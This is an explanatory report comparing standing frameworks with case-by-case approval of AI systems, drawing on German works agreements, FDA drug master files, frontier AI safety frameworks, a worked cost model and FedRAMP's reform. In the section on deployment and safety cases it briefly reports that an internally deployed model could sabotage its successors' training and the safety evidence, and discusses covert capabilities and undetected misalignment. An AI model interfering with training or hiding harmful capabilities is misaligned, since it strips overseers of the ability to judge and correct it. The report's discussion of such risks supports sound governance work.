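# Standing Frameworks and Case-by-Case Approval for New AI Deployments

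## What a standing framework and an individual approval are

Organisations that adopt AI systems, and companies that build them, must decide whether to allow each new system into use. A German company, for example, might want to introduce its twentieth AI tool this year, an assistant that transcribes meetings and drafts the minutes. The people who decide can work out afresh which documents they need, which risks count and who has the final say. Or they can settle those questions once, for all tools, and then consider only what is specific to this one.

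A *standing framework* is a set of rules that settles such questions for all tools. The organisation agrees the rules once, keeps them in force and judges each new AI system by them. An *individual approval* is the decision on one system under those rules. Where no framework exists, the decision on one system is a *separate approval*, or case-by-case approval. Both kinds of approval end in a yes or no about a single tool, but under a framework the people deciding have settled more beforehand.

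German companies use both methods. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the digital industry association Bitkom, describes three approaches. Some employers and employee representatives consult on each system as it comes up, some add AI clauses to an existing IT framework, and some agree on a separate framework for AI. The question arises more often as AI use spreads. In the Bitkom survey that the guide cites, 36 percent of companies used AI in 2025, up from 20 percent a year earlier.

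### The twentieth tool

Suppose management negotiated a framework, perhaps two years ago and without the meeting assistant in mind, with the *works council*, the body that employees elect to represent them inside the company. Under the model that Gehrmann and colleagues set out, the two sides agreed which documents the works council receives about a new tool and when, how it responds, and when either side can escalate a dispute. They may also have agreed to classify tools as green, yellow or red by risk. For a green tool, the employer only has to notify the works council. A yellow tool needs clearance from a special AI committee, and a red one needs the consent of the central works council, which represents employees across the company's sites.

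All of that happened at the upper tier, and the lower tier begins when the IT department proposes the assistant. The employer fills in a standard profile covering the tool's purpose, how it works, the data it processes, its expected effects on staff, and a provisional risk grade. The profile determines the route. Suppose the assistant is graded yellow because it records what employees say. The committee can then go straight to the points that matter for this tool, such as who can read the transcripts and whether a manager may use them in an appraisal.

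A green tool, perhaps a program that predicts when factory machines will need maintenance, could go live after the notice alone. This is a *fast route*, a shorter review for systems that a framework classes as low risk or already covered. A red tool would normally get a *full review*, the complete examination of one system, which can happen with or without a framework.

Nobody approves a green tool individually. The works council in effect consented in advance when it agreed what "green" means, so the decision that matters is now how the tool is graded. The employer proposes the grade. For yellow and red tools, the framework only sets the conditions under which the employer and the works council will talk, and Gehrmann and colleagues say explicitly that the talks may still end without agreement.

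Without a framework, the same employer and works council would have to agree on what the employer must disclose and who represents whom before they could discuss the transcripts. This would take time, but it would also leave open some questions that a framework would have settled two years earlier, based on what AI tools could do then.

### Three arrangements with a standing part

German works councils have unusual power. *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (Brenscheidt, 2026), a toolkit for employers, explains that any establishment with five or more employees may elect a works council, which is distinct from the trade unions that bargain over wages for a whole sector. German law gives the council co-determination over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. This is a veto, whereas French works councils can only insist that the employer inform and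 consult them. The courts consider whether a system is capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so the veto covers a great many AI tools. The two sides record their terms in a binding contract called a works agreement. A *framework works agreement* sets the rules for a whole class of systems, and addenda deal with single tools. Brenscheidt advises employers to work this way because the tools they name today will be gone within 18 months. *KI verstehen, bewerten und begrenzen* (Seibold and Grasy, 2022) recounts that management and the works council at IBM in Germany started from similar aims, including that people should continue to make the decisions.

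The second case comes from American drug regulation. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and its application has to account for ingredients and packaging that it may buy from others. A supplier that does not want to show its customers how it makes these can lodge a *drug master file*, a confidential technical file, with the FDA. Under the *Drug master files* section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the supplier authorises a customer in writing to rely on the file, and the agency consults the file when it reviews that customer's application. The customer never has to see the contents, and any number of applications can cite the same file. *Letters of Authorization* (Johnson, 2026), a presentation by an FDA supervisor, adds that no law requires anyone to lodge a master file, and that the agency cannot open one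 without a letter of authorisation.

Under *SOPP 8301*, the procedure that the FDA's biologics centre follows, the agency neither approves nor disapproves a master file, and a file cannot take the place of an application. For generic drug ingredients, the FDA publishes a list of files that have passed a completeness check, but according to its *Types of Drug Master Files (DMFs)*, this check does not replace the full scientific review of whether a file is adequate to support an application.

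The third case concerns the companies that make *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A model is the trained program, and the meeting assistant would be a product that a vendor built around one. Since September 2023, some of these companies have published a *safety framework*, a set of rules for assessing severe risks from their models and choosing safeguards. The evaluation organisation METR counted twelve such companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Each company decides on each new model under its own framework and records the assessment and the decision in a *model report*. The system card that companies publish with a new model often serves as this report.

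### Deployment, thresholds and safety cases

*Deployment* means putting a model into use, either externally, by customers or the public, or internally, by the AI company's own staff and automated processes. Internal deployment sometimes begins long before any release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats the two separately, with alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale for external use. (*Misalignment* means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.) A framework that required approval only at public release would leave a gap, because a model can do damage while only the company is using it. For example, according to Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model that an AI company uses heavily in its own work could interfere with the training of its successors and with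 the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, named in a safety framework, at which the company should apply stronger safeguards. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. Most are described in words, so someone has to test the model and judge whether it fits the description. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science background to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI tested its model Astra against a threshold in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that the model, if suitably equipped, could find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing every stage. This made Astra the first OpenAI model to reach the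 threshold the company calls Critical. The designation called for stronger safeguards but did not forbid release, much as a red grade sends a workplace tool to the central works council.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. AI companies took the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows roughly what one looks like. Its argument rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed, and the second is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The third, that severe and pervasive misalignment has not gone undetected, is supported by four further claims, one of which appeals to experience with earlier Anthropic models. Several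 claims are hedged with words like "somewhat unlikely", and the chapter lists weak points in the argument, such as the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly as models grow. A reader who doubts the conclusion can look for the step that fails, which is hard to do with a general assurance. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) described safety cases as an aspiration the company was building towards, and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation would be difficult.

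Thresholds are part of the framework, and safety cases are part of the decision on a particular system, but in practice the two tiers overlap somewhat. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each release, and expects to analyse similar models as a group. One argument may then support several approvals, as one master file can support applications for several drugs.

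### Four questions for any arrangement

Standing frameworks differ in kind. A framework works agreement is a contract that two parties negotiated. A drug master file is a body of evidence, and it is a framework only in a loose sense, since the rules for judging a drug come from the FDA and the file just saves everyone from repeatedly submitting and protecting the same information. A safety framework is a company's own policy, which the company can rewrite.

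The same rules can be a policy or a contract within a single firm. A German employer may issue an AI policy to its staff as an instruction and change it on its own. If it puts the same clauses into a works agreement, Gehrmann and colleagues note, it needs the works council's consent to change them.

Anthropic's framework shows how much a developer can rewrite its own policy. The company calls the policy voluntary and a "living document", and it issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that, under the first version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The third version, of February 2026, changed the policy substantially. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors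 from what it recommends for the whole industry, and declines to commit to the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but a works council would have had the chance to refuse it.

A reader can see these differences in any arrangement of this type by asking who writes the standing part, who approves the individual system, who can change the standing part, and what happens if the two sides disagree.

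| | Framework works agreement | Drug master file | AI company's safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | Employer and works council, by voluntary agreement | The holder of the file, often a supplier | The company |
| Who approves the single system? | The works council or a committee; for low-risk tools a notice can suffice | The FDA, when it decides on a drug application that cites the file | The company; at Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
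| Who can change it? | Employer and works council together | The holder, who must notify every authorised user in writing | The company; at Anthropic, the Board, on a proposal from the same two officers |
| What if the two sides disagree? | On a tool: a conciliation board can make a binding decision. On the framework: there is none | The FDA decides on the application | The company decides; staff and outside reviewers can object |

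In Germany, if an employer and works council cannot agree on a tool that falls under co-determination, either can take the matter to a conciliation board, whose decision binds both. But neither can force the other to accept a framework that covers AI tools in general. If talks on a framework fail, they return to separate approvals and the works council keeps its veto, so it can hold out for better terms.

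With drugs, the supplier controls the standing part, the file, and may change it without asking its customers, but it has no say in whether the drugs that depend on the file are approved.

An AI company usually both sets its own framework and approves individual deployments, and it is not obvious who else would take on either role. Anthropic's policy includes some checks. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and outside reviewers, where the company uses them, may publish their disagreements. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose much of the same risk, the Board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve the Risk Report. None of these checks gives an outsider a veto. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though each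 developer still writes its own.

A company with this much discretion can also be stricter than its rules require. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The Responsible Scaling Policy allowed such a pause but did not generally require one. Anthropic made the decision itself and can presumably end the pause the same way.

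## Choosing between a standing framework and separate approvals

A framework takes time to set up before the first system arrives, and it saves time overall only if the organisation uses it to decide on enough systems. Lawmakers face a similar choice when they decide how much to specify in a statute and how much to leave to the courts. Kaplow (1992) analyses the economics of that choice in *Rules Versus Standards*.

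Kaplow compares two kinds of legal command. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, gets its content before anyone acts. A standard, in the legal sense, gets its content afterwards, as when the law tells people to drive at a reasonable speed and a court later decides whether somebody did. Rules usually take more work to create, because the lawmaker has to find out in advance which speed is sensible, but the lawmaker does that work only once. Standards take more work to use, because each driver has to guess what a court would say and the court has to work out the answer again in every case. Rules are therefore better when similar cases recur, and standards are better when cases are rare or unlike one another.

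A standing framework resembles Kaplow's rule, and a separate approval resembles the standard. The match is loose, since a court judges conduct after the event, while reviewers approve an AI system before anyone uses it. But without a framework, the IT department that proposes a tool still learns what reviewers will accept only at the end of the review. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a command if they can easily find out beforehand what it requires. An IT department that knows the works council will refuse any tool that shows transcripts to managers can buy a product without that function and avoid the argument. Counting only review hours leaves out this benefit.

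### Systems that recur but change in kind

The argument for rules works only if one answer fits every case, and AI systems don't always meet that condition. A company's second meeting assistant raises the same questions as its first, but the third may also send follow-up emails and open support tickets on its own. The company's rule about who can read transcripts is still good but doesn't cover the emails. If workplace tools turn over as fast as Brenscheidt expects, a gap like this will appear at least once in the life of most frameworks.

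*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier models in the United States, opens with a case in which a company's routine checks missed the danger in a new product. In 1937 the drug company S.E. Massengill developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. Its control laboratory tested the liquid for flavour, appearance and fragrance and cleared it, but nobody tested it for toxicity. The company shipped 633 crates. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died.

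Frameworks can still be useful despite this, because the questions in a review go out of date at different speeds. The rules on who receives the documents, how long they have to respond and who settles a dispute are the same for a transcription tool as for one that sends emails, but the functions that count as low risk may be different in a year. An organisation can therefore settle procedure once and either put an expiry date on its judgements about technology or leave them to the individual approval.

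Kaplow separates the timing of a command from its level of detail. Suppose a works agreement puts every tool that records speech in the middle risk category. This rule is simple and made in advance, but it covers a harmless dictation program and misses a program that infers employees' moods from their typing. A more detailed rule could classify both correctly, but it would take longer to write and apply, and the next generation of tools would probably make its details obsolete first. An organisation that expects rapid change therefore has some reason to keep its advance rules short, even if they grade a few tools wrongly, provided someone can correct a grade that is plainly wrong.

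### The case for examining each product

Drug and aircraft regulators examine products one at a time. *Certified Safe* calls this approval regulation, in which a firm may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments on that product. Congress gave the FDA this kind of power over new drugs in 1938, after the sulfanilamide deaths.

*Certified Safe* gives several reasons to treat frontier models in the same way. Few exist because training one costs so much. Developers build them in similar stages, so a regulator can attach its checks to those stages. A developer knows far more about its model than the government or the public does, and requiring permission makes it share some of that knowledge. The proposal also stresses that new abilities have sometimes appeared suddenly. If so, experience with the last model is a weak guide to the next,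 and rules based on that experience are weak too.

Under the proposal, the regulator lists requirements for each model while the developer is training it, and the developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one. This goes further than filling in a standard profile with new answers, because the reviewers also consider which questions to ask, a step that Massengill's laboratory skipped.

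*Certified Safe* cites American commercial aviation as evidence that this can work. The industry had two fatalities between 2010 and 2024 while operating more than ten million flights a year. That record is impressive, but it also reflects pilot training, maintenance and accident investigation. Aviation is also an impure example of separate approval, because the Federal Aviation Administration certifies a *type* of aircraft, and the certificate then covers every aircraft the manufacturer builds to that design.

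The proposal lists five difficulties. Three concern government control: a developer might use an unapproved model internally, a threshold based on computing power might fail to exempt safe models, and the paperwork might slow American developers down. The other two are more basic. Somebody has to write a list of requirements specific and complete enough to show that a model is ready, and devise experiments that reliably test each one. Rejecting a framework does not remove these two problems, because reviewers who cannot say what makes systems safe in general will struggle to say what makes a particular system safe. With separate approvals, reviewers can try again each time, whereas under a framework they must keep to their best guess until the next revision.

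The premise that there are few models also applies poorly to organisations that adopt AI. Frontier developers release a limited number of expensive models, but a company considering its twentieth tool will soon consider its thirtieth. Whether it can assess each tool from scratch depends partly on how many there are.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. An organisation considers 24 AI systems over two years. Ten percent are harmful, meaning the organisation would refuse them if it knew everything about them, so on average 2.4 of the 24 are harmful.

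A separate approval takes 80 hours of staff time and catches 90 percent of harmful systems. Twenty-four approvals take 1,920 hours and miss an average of 0.24 of the 2.4 harmful systems expected.

A framework takes 800 hours to write and revise over the two years. Its fast route takes 20 hours per system and catches 70 percent of harmful systems. If every system takes the fast route, the organisation spends 800 + (24 × 20) = 1,280 hours and misses 0.3 × 2.4 = 0.72 harmful systems.

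The organisation can also use the framework to decide which systems get a full review. Suppose it picks out the six riskiest systems, and these include 80 percent of the harmful ones, or 1.92 of the 2.4. The six get a full review of 80 hours each and the other 18 take the fast route, which makes 800 + 480 + 360 = 1,640 hours. The full reviews miss a tenth of the 1.92, or 0.192, and the fast route misses three tenths of the remaining 0.48, or 0.144, for a total of 0.336 harmful systems missed.

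To compare the three options, the organisation has to decide how much weight to give a miss. If it expresses that weight in staff hours, the total for each option is the hours spent on review plus the number of misses times the hours assigned to each miss.

| | Fast route for all | Sorting | Separate approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review hours | 1,280 | 1,640 | 1,920 |
| Harmful systems missed | 0.72 | 0.336 | 0.24 |
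| Full cost if a miss costs 500 hours | **1,640** | 1,808 | 2,040 |
| Full cost if a miss costs 2,000 hours | 2,720 | **2,312** | 2,400 |
| Full cost if a miss costs 5,000 hours | 4,880 | 3,320 | **3,120** |

Sorting deployments takes 360 more hours than sending them all through the fast route, and it prevents 0.384 misses. The extra time is justified if preventing one miss is worth more than 360 ÷ 0.384, or about 940 hours. Separate approvals take another 280 hours and prevent another 0.096 misses, so they are justified only if preventing one miss is worth more than 280 ÷ 0.096, or about 2,900 hours.

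940 hours is roughly half a working year for one employee. An assistant that sometimes garbles the minutes probably does less harm than losing that much working time, but a recruitment tool that screens out qualified older applicants for a year could easily do more harm than losing 2,900 hours.

Most organisations have both kinds of tool, so a single figure for the harm from every miss is too crude. Once the framework exists, the organisation can decide for each system whether a full review is worth the extra 60 hours. A full review raises the chance of catching a harmful system from 70 to 90 percent, so it is worthwhile when 0.2 × (the chance that the system is harmful) × (the harm from a miss, measured in hours) is more than 60. This means the chance times the harm must be more than 300 hours. A tool with a 3 percent chance of being harmful therefore deserves a full review if a miss would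 do harm equivalent to more than 10,000 hours, while for a tool with a 30 percent chance the threshold is 1,000 hours.

The upper threshold of 2,900 hours also assumes that a full review takes 80 hours with or without a framework, which is questionable. If the framework has already settled who gets which documents, reviewers should need less time. At 60 hours per full review, sorting would come to 1,520 hours in total and would remain the best choice until the loss from a miss reached about 4,200 hours.

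### The inputs that are hardest to know

An organisation can measure how long its reviews take by keeping a log. Catch rates are much harder to measure, because a harmful system that slips through may go unnoticed for years, and one organisation sees too few harmful systems to learn from. Suppose its reviewers see two in two years and catch both. That record hardly distinguishes a good process from a mediocre one, since it would occur 81 percent of the time if the true catch rate were 90 percent and 49 percent of the time if it were 70 percent.

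The thresholds are sensitive to these unknowns. If 5 percent of systems are harmful instead of 10 percent, both thresholds double, to about 1,900 and 5,800 hours. If the fast route catches only 50 percent of harmful systems, both halve.

Whether sorting is worthwhile depends on how well the organisation picks out the risky systems. In the example, the top six include 80 percent of the harmful ones. If they included only 40 percent, sorting would never be the best option. The organisation would do best to use the fast route for all systems if each miss lost it up to about 1,300 hours, and separate approvals if each miss lost it more. With the other figures unchanged, sorting is the best option for some number of hours lost per miss only if the top six include more than about 56 percent of the harmful systems. An employer who proposes the risk grade, as under the German model, can lower that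 share without breaking any rule by grading too optimistically.

A framework also takes time to keep up to date, especially if AI changes in kind. Counting hours alone, a framework with a fast route for all breaks even at the fourteenth system, and one with sorting at the eighteenth. If new kinds of tools force so many revisions that writing and updating the framework takes more than 1,080 hours over the two years, sorting takes longer than separate approvals and also misses more. Above 1,440 hours, the same is true of the fast route for all. An organisation that had to write its framework twice in two years, at 800 hours each time, would spend 1,600 hours on it and would have done better with separate approvals.

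Estimates of the harm from a missed problem depend partly on who makes them. Management pays for the review hours, while employees or customers may suffer most of the harm. A company that counts only its own losses will tend to arrive at a low estimate and choose a fast approval route. A works council would probably arrive at a higher estimate, so the two could disagree about the right arrangement even if they agreed on every other number.

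### Shared error

The average number of misses in the example doesn't show an important difference between the two methods. Suppose reviewers judge ten systems separately, with an independent 10 percent chance of error on each. Now suppose they judge all ten under one rule, which has a 10 percent chance of being wrong for all of them. Both methods produce one error on average.

If the ten judgements are independent, the chance of five or more errors is about 0.16 percent. Under the shared rule it is 10 percent, about sixty times higher, because when the rule is wrong, all ten judgements are wrong. But the shared rule produces no errors 90 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for ten independent judgements.

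Which option is riskier depends on how many errors the organisation can withstand. An organisation that can easily withdraw one bad tool, but could not cope with five at once, has reason to prefer separate approvals. If a single error would be a disaster, the shared rule is better, because its chance of producing at least one error is 10 percent, compared with 65 percent under separate approvals.

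Real reviews fall between these two extremes. Separate reviewers often read the same supplier's documents, and many products run on the same few underlying models, so reviewers can share a blind spot even without a common rule. Even a small overlap matters a good deal. If there is a 5 percent chance that a common blind spot causes errors in all ten reviews, and independent errors make up the rest of the average, the chance of five or more errors is about 5 percent. An organisation that chooses separate approvals partly for their independence should check how independent the reviews are.

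An error in a standing framework is at least easier to correct. Once someone notices that a rule is wrong, the organisation can change it and reopen every approval that relied on it, whereas mistakes in separate approvals have to be found one by one. But this works only if someone notices the error and the organisation is willing to reopen approvals for systems that people depend on.

### FedRAMP before and after its reform

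The US Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) combines a standing framework with approvals that many agencies can reuse. The government set it up in 2011 so that agencies could share security reviews of cloud services. Before then, each agency vetted services itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently (Dudley and Burke, 2026, *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*). Under FedRAMP, an agency can rely on an existing review against common requirements, then make its own decision to use the service.

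FedRAMP authorisation was slow for years. In a review of its fiscal year, FedRAMP (2025) wrote that it had authorised only a little more than 350 services in 13 years. When that fiscal year began in October 2024, final authorisation took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Almost 90 services were waiting, and FedRAMP planned to authorise 50 of them within the year. A new supplier could expect the whole process to take two to three years, if it could find an agency to sponsor it. A shared review saves each agency work, but it also puts every supplier in the same queue, and the worked example does not account for the resulting delay.

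The reform began with a White House memorandum in July 2024. Late that year, FedRAMP assigned nearly all its staff to the backlog. Its board also let final reviewers focus on whether agencies had the information to weigh the risks, instead of trying to eliminate all risk. In March 2025, the programme announced a new route, FedRAMP 20x, in which suppliers demonstrate their security with measured results, and automation replaces much of the written description.

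Authorisations rose and waits shortened quickly. A spokesperson for the General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, told FedScoop there were 49 authorisations in fiscal 2024. According to FedRAMP's timeline of the reform, there were 144 in fiscal 2025, and the backlog was gone by September. GSA (2025) put the average wait at the time of the memorandum at over a year. By August 2025, GSA estimated it at about five weeks, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). The next month, FedRAMP reported in its own review that final review took less than 30 days. In a letter published in December, FedRAMP (2025) wrote that reviews on the traditional route were still faster than the 30-day target.

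Most of the increase in authorisations must have come from the extra reviewers and the narrower question they had to answer, because 131 of the 144 came through the traditional route, not the new automated one. Some of it came from clearing the old queue. The 30 days begin when a supplier submits a finished package, so they exclude the months of preparation and outside assessment beforehand.

FedRAMP 20x itself took longer to arrive. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported that about 19 months after the announcement, the AI company Perplexity became the first to complete the full process in the class closest to "moderate", the most common of the old levels. By then, seven products had the new entry-level certification and nearly 100 more had started the process. In its two pilots, FedRAMP initially authorised 12 of 26 submissions and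 then 8 of 14, and authorised more later, which suggests that its reviewers did not approve everything automatically.

The point of the programme, however, is reuse, and there is now less public evidence about it. FedRAMP counted 350 new cases in fiscal 2025 in which an agency authorised a service by reusing existing work. In July 2026, according to its change log, FedRAMP stopped showing reuse figures publicly. The public record covers the time side of the worked example fairly well, but none of the published totals show how many insecure services the reviewers caught or missed before and after the reform.

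### What critics say was lost

The best evidence on missed problems comes from a single product, GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data with many components from Office 365. According to Dudley and Burke, the Justice Department reviewed it against FedRAMP's requirements and authorised it in early 2020. FedRAMP's own reviewers then asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the service encrypts data as it travels between servers. They spent 480 hours on the review, six times as long as the full review in the worked example, and held 18 technical sessions. They never got past the email program, and FedRAMP ended the talks in October 2023. Microsoft's representative told the reporters that no standard for such diagrams existed, and the company says it supplied the information in other ways.

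A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. The team got through two of the many components and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a cover report warning of unknown risks. The team wrote that turning it down would have affected agencies already using it.

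Those agencies were using Microsoft's GCC High because the Justice Department's approval had served as a signal to the rest of the government, so one department's judgement became a shared one in practice. By the time FedRAMP's experts reached their own view, refusal had become so difficult that their view made little difference. Many agencies came to depend on a product that the reviewers could not vouch for, although nobody has shown that it was insecure and Microsoft maintains that it meets federal requirements.

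The GCC High case is weaker evidence against the 2025 reform than it may look, because supporters of faster review can cite it too. The trouble began under the old process, and the slow pace contributed to it, because the service spread while reviewers waited for answers. A reviewer with a firm deadline and the power to refuse might have stopped it in 2020.

The critics' stronger complaint is about FedRAMP's current purpose. The 2024 memorandum described an expert programme that would analyse and validate suppliers' security claims. GSA told Dudley and Burke that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who helped write the memorandum, objects that the public expects more than paper-pushing when something goes wrong. In a separate ProPublica article, former employees call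 FedRAMP little more than a rubber stamp for the industry. GSA replied that the programme has strengthened its oversight and accountability.

Leaving the judgement to agencies makes sense if they can exercise it, and many apparently cannot. Dudley and Burke found that agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review. They then rely on outside assessors whom the suppliers choose and pay. Two such firms recommended GCC High, although a former reviewer says both had privately told FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed about it. One firm denies this and the other declined to comment. *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Congress's audit office had told three agencies, including the State Department, to fully implement continuous monitoring of their cloud services. If an agency neither examines a service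 at the start nor monitors it afterwards, the 30-day review may be the last time anyone in government examines it closely.

AI products will test this soon, because FedRAMP has given some of them priority since August 2025. For the first three, FedRAMP planned to act as the assessor itself, which it had never done, and to go through the evidence with agency officials in person. That would address the problems of assessors being paid by suppliers and agencies lacking experience, at least for those products. But it would also require staff, and FedRAMP began the fiscal year in October 2025 with nearly ten full-time posts unfilled. It called hiring and keeping qualified staff its biggest risk.

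## How German works agreements set rules and sort new AI systems

FedRAMP's reviewers found GCC High hard to refuse because agencies already depended on it. A German works council can usually refuse more easily, because the employer needs its consent before many AI tools can go into use. A framework works agreement can speed up these decisions, but some also let the employer start using a tool before the works council has decided.

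### Why the employer needs consent

The veto comes from section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, the statute that governs works councils. It gives the council a say when the employer introduces technical devices intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply it more broadly, to devices that are merely capable of such monitoring. Much workplace software meets that test because it records who did what and when. According to Seibold and Grasy, the right covers a whole software product even if only one part of it could monitor employees.

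In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court, a court of first instance, set a limit on the veto in a case about employees who used ChatGPT through a web browser. Gehrmann and colleagues cite the case as an example of a tool being unsuitable for monitoring because the employer has no access to the data from its use. The veto would presumably apply if the same employer bought a company version that showed administrators what each person typed, because the test is what the employer can see. A chatbot that gives the employer no usage data could fall outside no. 6 even if its answers to staff about customers' contracts are wrong.

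Other parts of the Act also give the works council a say over health protection, over leave plans that an AI tool draws up, and over guidelines for hiring or dismissing people if the employer uses AI to write them. But in December 2024 the regional labour court of Hesse held that data protection is not part of the enforceable right under no. 6. A council therefore cannot use that right to impose deletion periods or a place of storage.

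The conciliation board, which settles disputes over tools that fall under the veto, has equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral chair. In *1 ABR 20/24* (2026), a case about annual leave, Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) explained that one side can call the board alone only in cases listed in the statute or added by a collective agreement with a union. The statute does not list a general framework for AI, so such a framework remains voluntary.

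The works council can also bring in an expert under section 80(3). Since a 2021 reform, the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess AI. The employer can no longer object that the council knows enough already or that the company has its own specialists. The two sides still have to agree on the person, the amount of work and the fee. The documents accompanying the law mention 833 euros a day as a guide for the fee. If the council and the employer cannot agree, the council can ask the labour court to replace the employer's consent.

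Because a framework is voluntary, each side needs a reason to sign. The employer gets a faster and more predictable procedure. The works council can get things that the statute does not guarantee. For example, an employer must hand over the documents it already has about a tool but does not have to write new ones, whereas a framework can require it to write a fact sheet for every tool. A framework can also include the deletion periods that the council could not force through under no. 6.

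### How far consent in advance can go

When a tool goes live after a simple notice, the employer relies on consent that the works council gave before anyone had proposed the tool. German law limits such advance consent. In a 2005 ruling summarised by the legal publisher Haufe, the Federal Labour Court held that a works council may not give up the substance of its statutory rights. An agreement is void if it leaves the employer the final decision in the core area of co-determination.

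In an order reproduced by the legal database Omnilex (2018), the Federal Labour Court barred an employer from ordering overtime for delivery staff on the day after a warning strike unless the works council had consented or the conciliation board had ruled, with a fine of up to 10,000 euros for each breach. But the court made an exception for cases covered by an existing works agreement, so it apparently accepted that a council can still consent in advance for defined situations.

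Together the two cases suggest how to write a fast route that courts would uphold, although neither concerned software. If a framework lets translation tools go live on notice, provided that managers cannot open individual usage logs, the works council has exercised its right by agreeing to that description. If the framework instead lets the employer introduce any tool it considers harmless, the employer has the final decision, and the clause would probably be void. Even a precise description gives limited protection if the council cannot challenge the employer's risk grade, because the employer then decides which tools fit the description.

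### From scope to dispute

The parties first have to settle which tools the framework covers. Gehrmann and colleagues recommend a broad scope. *Betriebsvereinbarung Nutzung von KI-Systemen* (2025), a template from the Bavarian metal and electrical employers' association bayme vbm, uses the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system. The template's guidelines warn staff that this definition covers a lot of ordinary software.

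People can dispute whether a tool meets a framework's definition of AI. *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management* (2026), an interview study of German companies, reports that group discussions often turned into debates about what AI is. Vendors may advertise the AI in a product to attract buyers, and people may play it down to avoid scrutiny from employee representatives. Calling a tool "analytics" does not remove the veto, but it may keep the tool out of the AI framework, so the employer would not have to provide an AI fact sheet or risk grade.

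The fact sheet comes next. In the model Gehrmann and colleagues describe, it is the binding basis for choosing the review route, so an omission can send a tool to the wrong reviewers. If the employer doesn't mention that a meeting assistant can also rate speakers' tone of voice, the tool may get a shorter review than it should.

*Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (Ranft and Wannöffel, 2026) presents a template from a joint office of Ruhr University Bochum and the metalworkers' union IG Metall. The template requires management to complete the documents before it buys the tool. A works council that sees them at that stage can still ask for a different product, but once the company has signed a contract, the council can often ask only for different settings.

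The risk grade on the fact sheet puts a tool on the green, yellow or red route, and it can also determine whether the council gets an expert. The statute treats an expert as necessary for AI in general, but Gehrmann and colleagues suggest making the need for one depend on the agreed risk class. A council that accepts this could lack outside help when it suspects that the employer has graded a tool too low.

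A committee's release of a yellow tool is legally weaker than a works agreement. Committees can exercise the council's rights only through informal arrangements with the employer, which bind the two sides, whereas a works agreement also gives employees rights. Employers usually prefer committees because coordination is easier. But if the committee clears the meeting assistant on condition that managers keep transcripts out of appraisals, an employee may not be able to rely on that condition directly.

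Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2023 Federal Labour Court ruling that breaking agreed limits on monitoring does not by itself stop an employer from using the results as evidence in court. Even a full works agreement cannot change that, although a breach of data protection law sometimes keeps the results out. A works council worried about recordings therefore has good reason to insist that the tool delete them, rather than accept a promise that nobody will use them.

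Before the final decision, the parties can agree on a pilot, which the works council tolerates for a limited time without consenting to regular use. For high-risk systems, the parties can also agree that regular use begins only after a successful pilot.

Gehrmann and colleagues recommend trying the least formal way of resolving a dispute first. Two colleagues who trust each other might talk in private, and if that fails, a joint commission with two members from each side might take over. Mediation is cheaper and faster than the conciliation board, but it cannot impose a result. The framework can list acceptable chairs for the conciliation board in order of preference, so the parties don't have to argue about the chair during a dispute.

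### IBM's five categories

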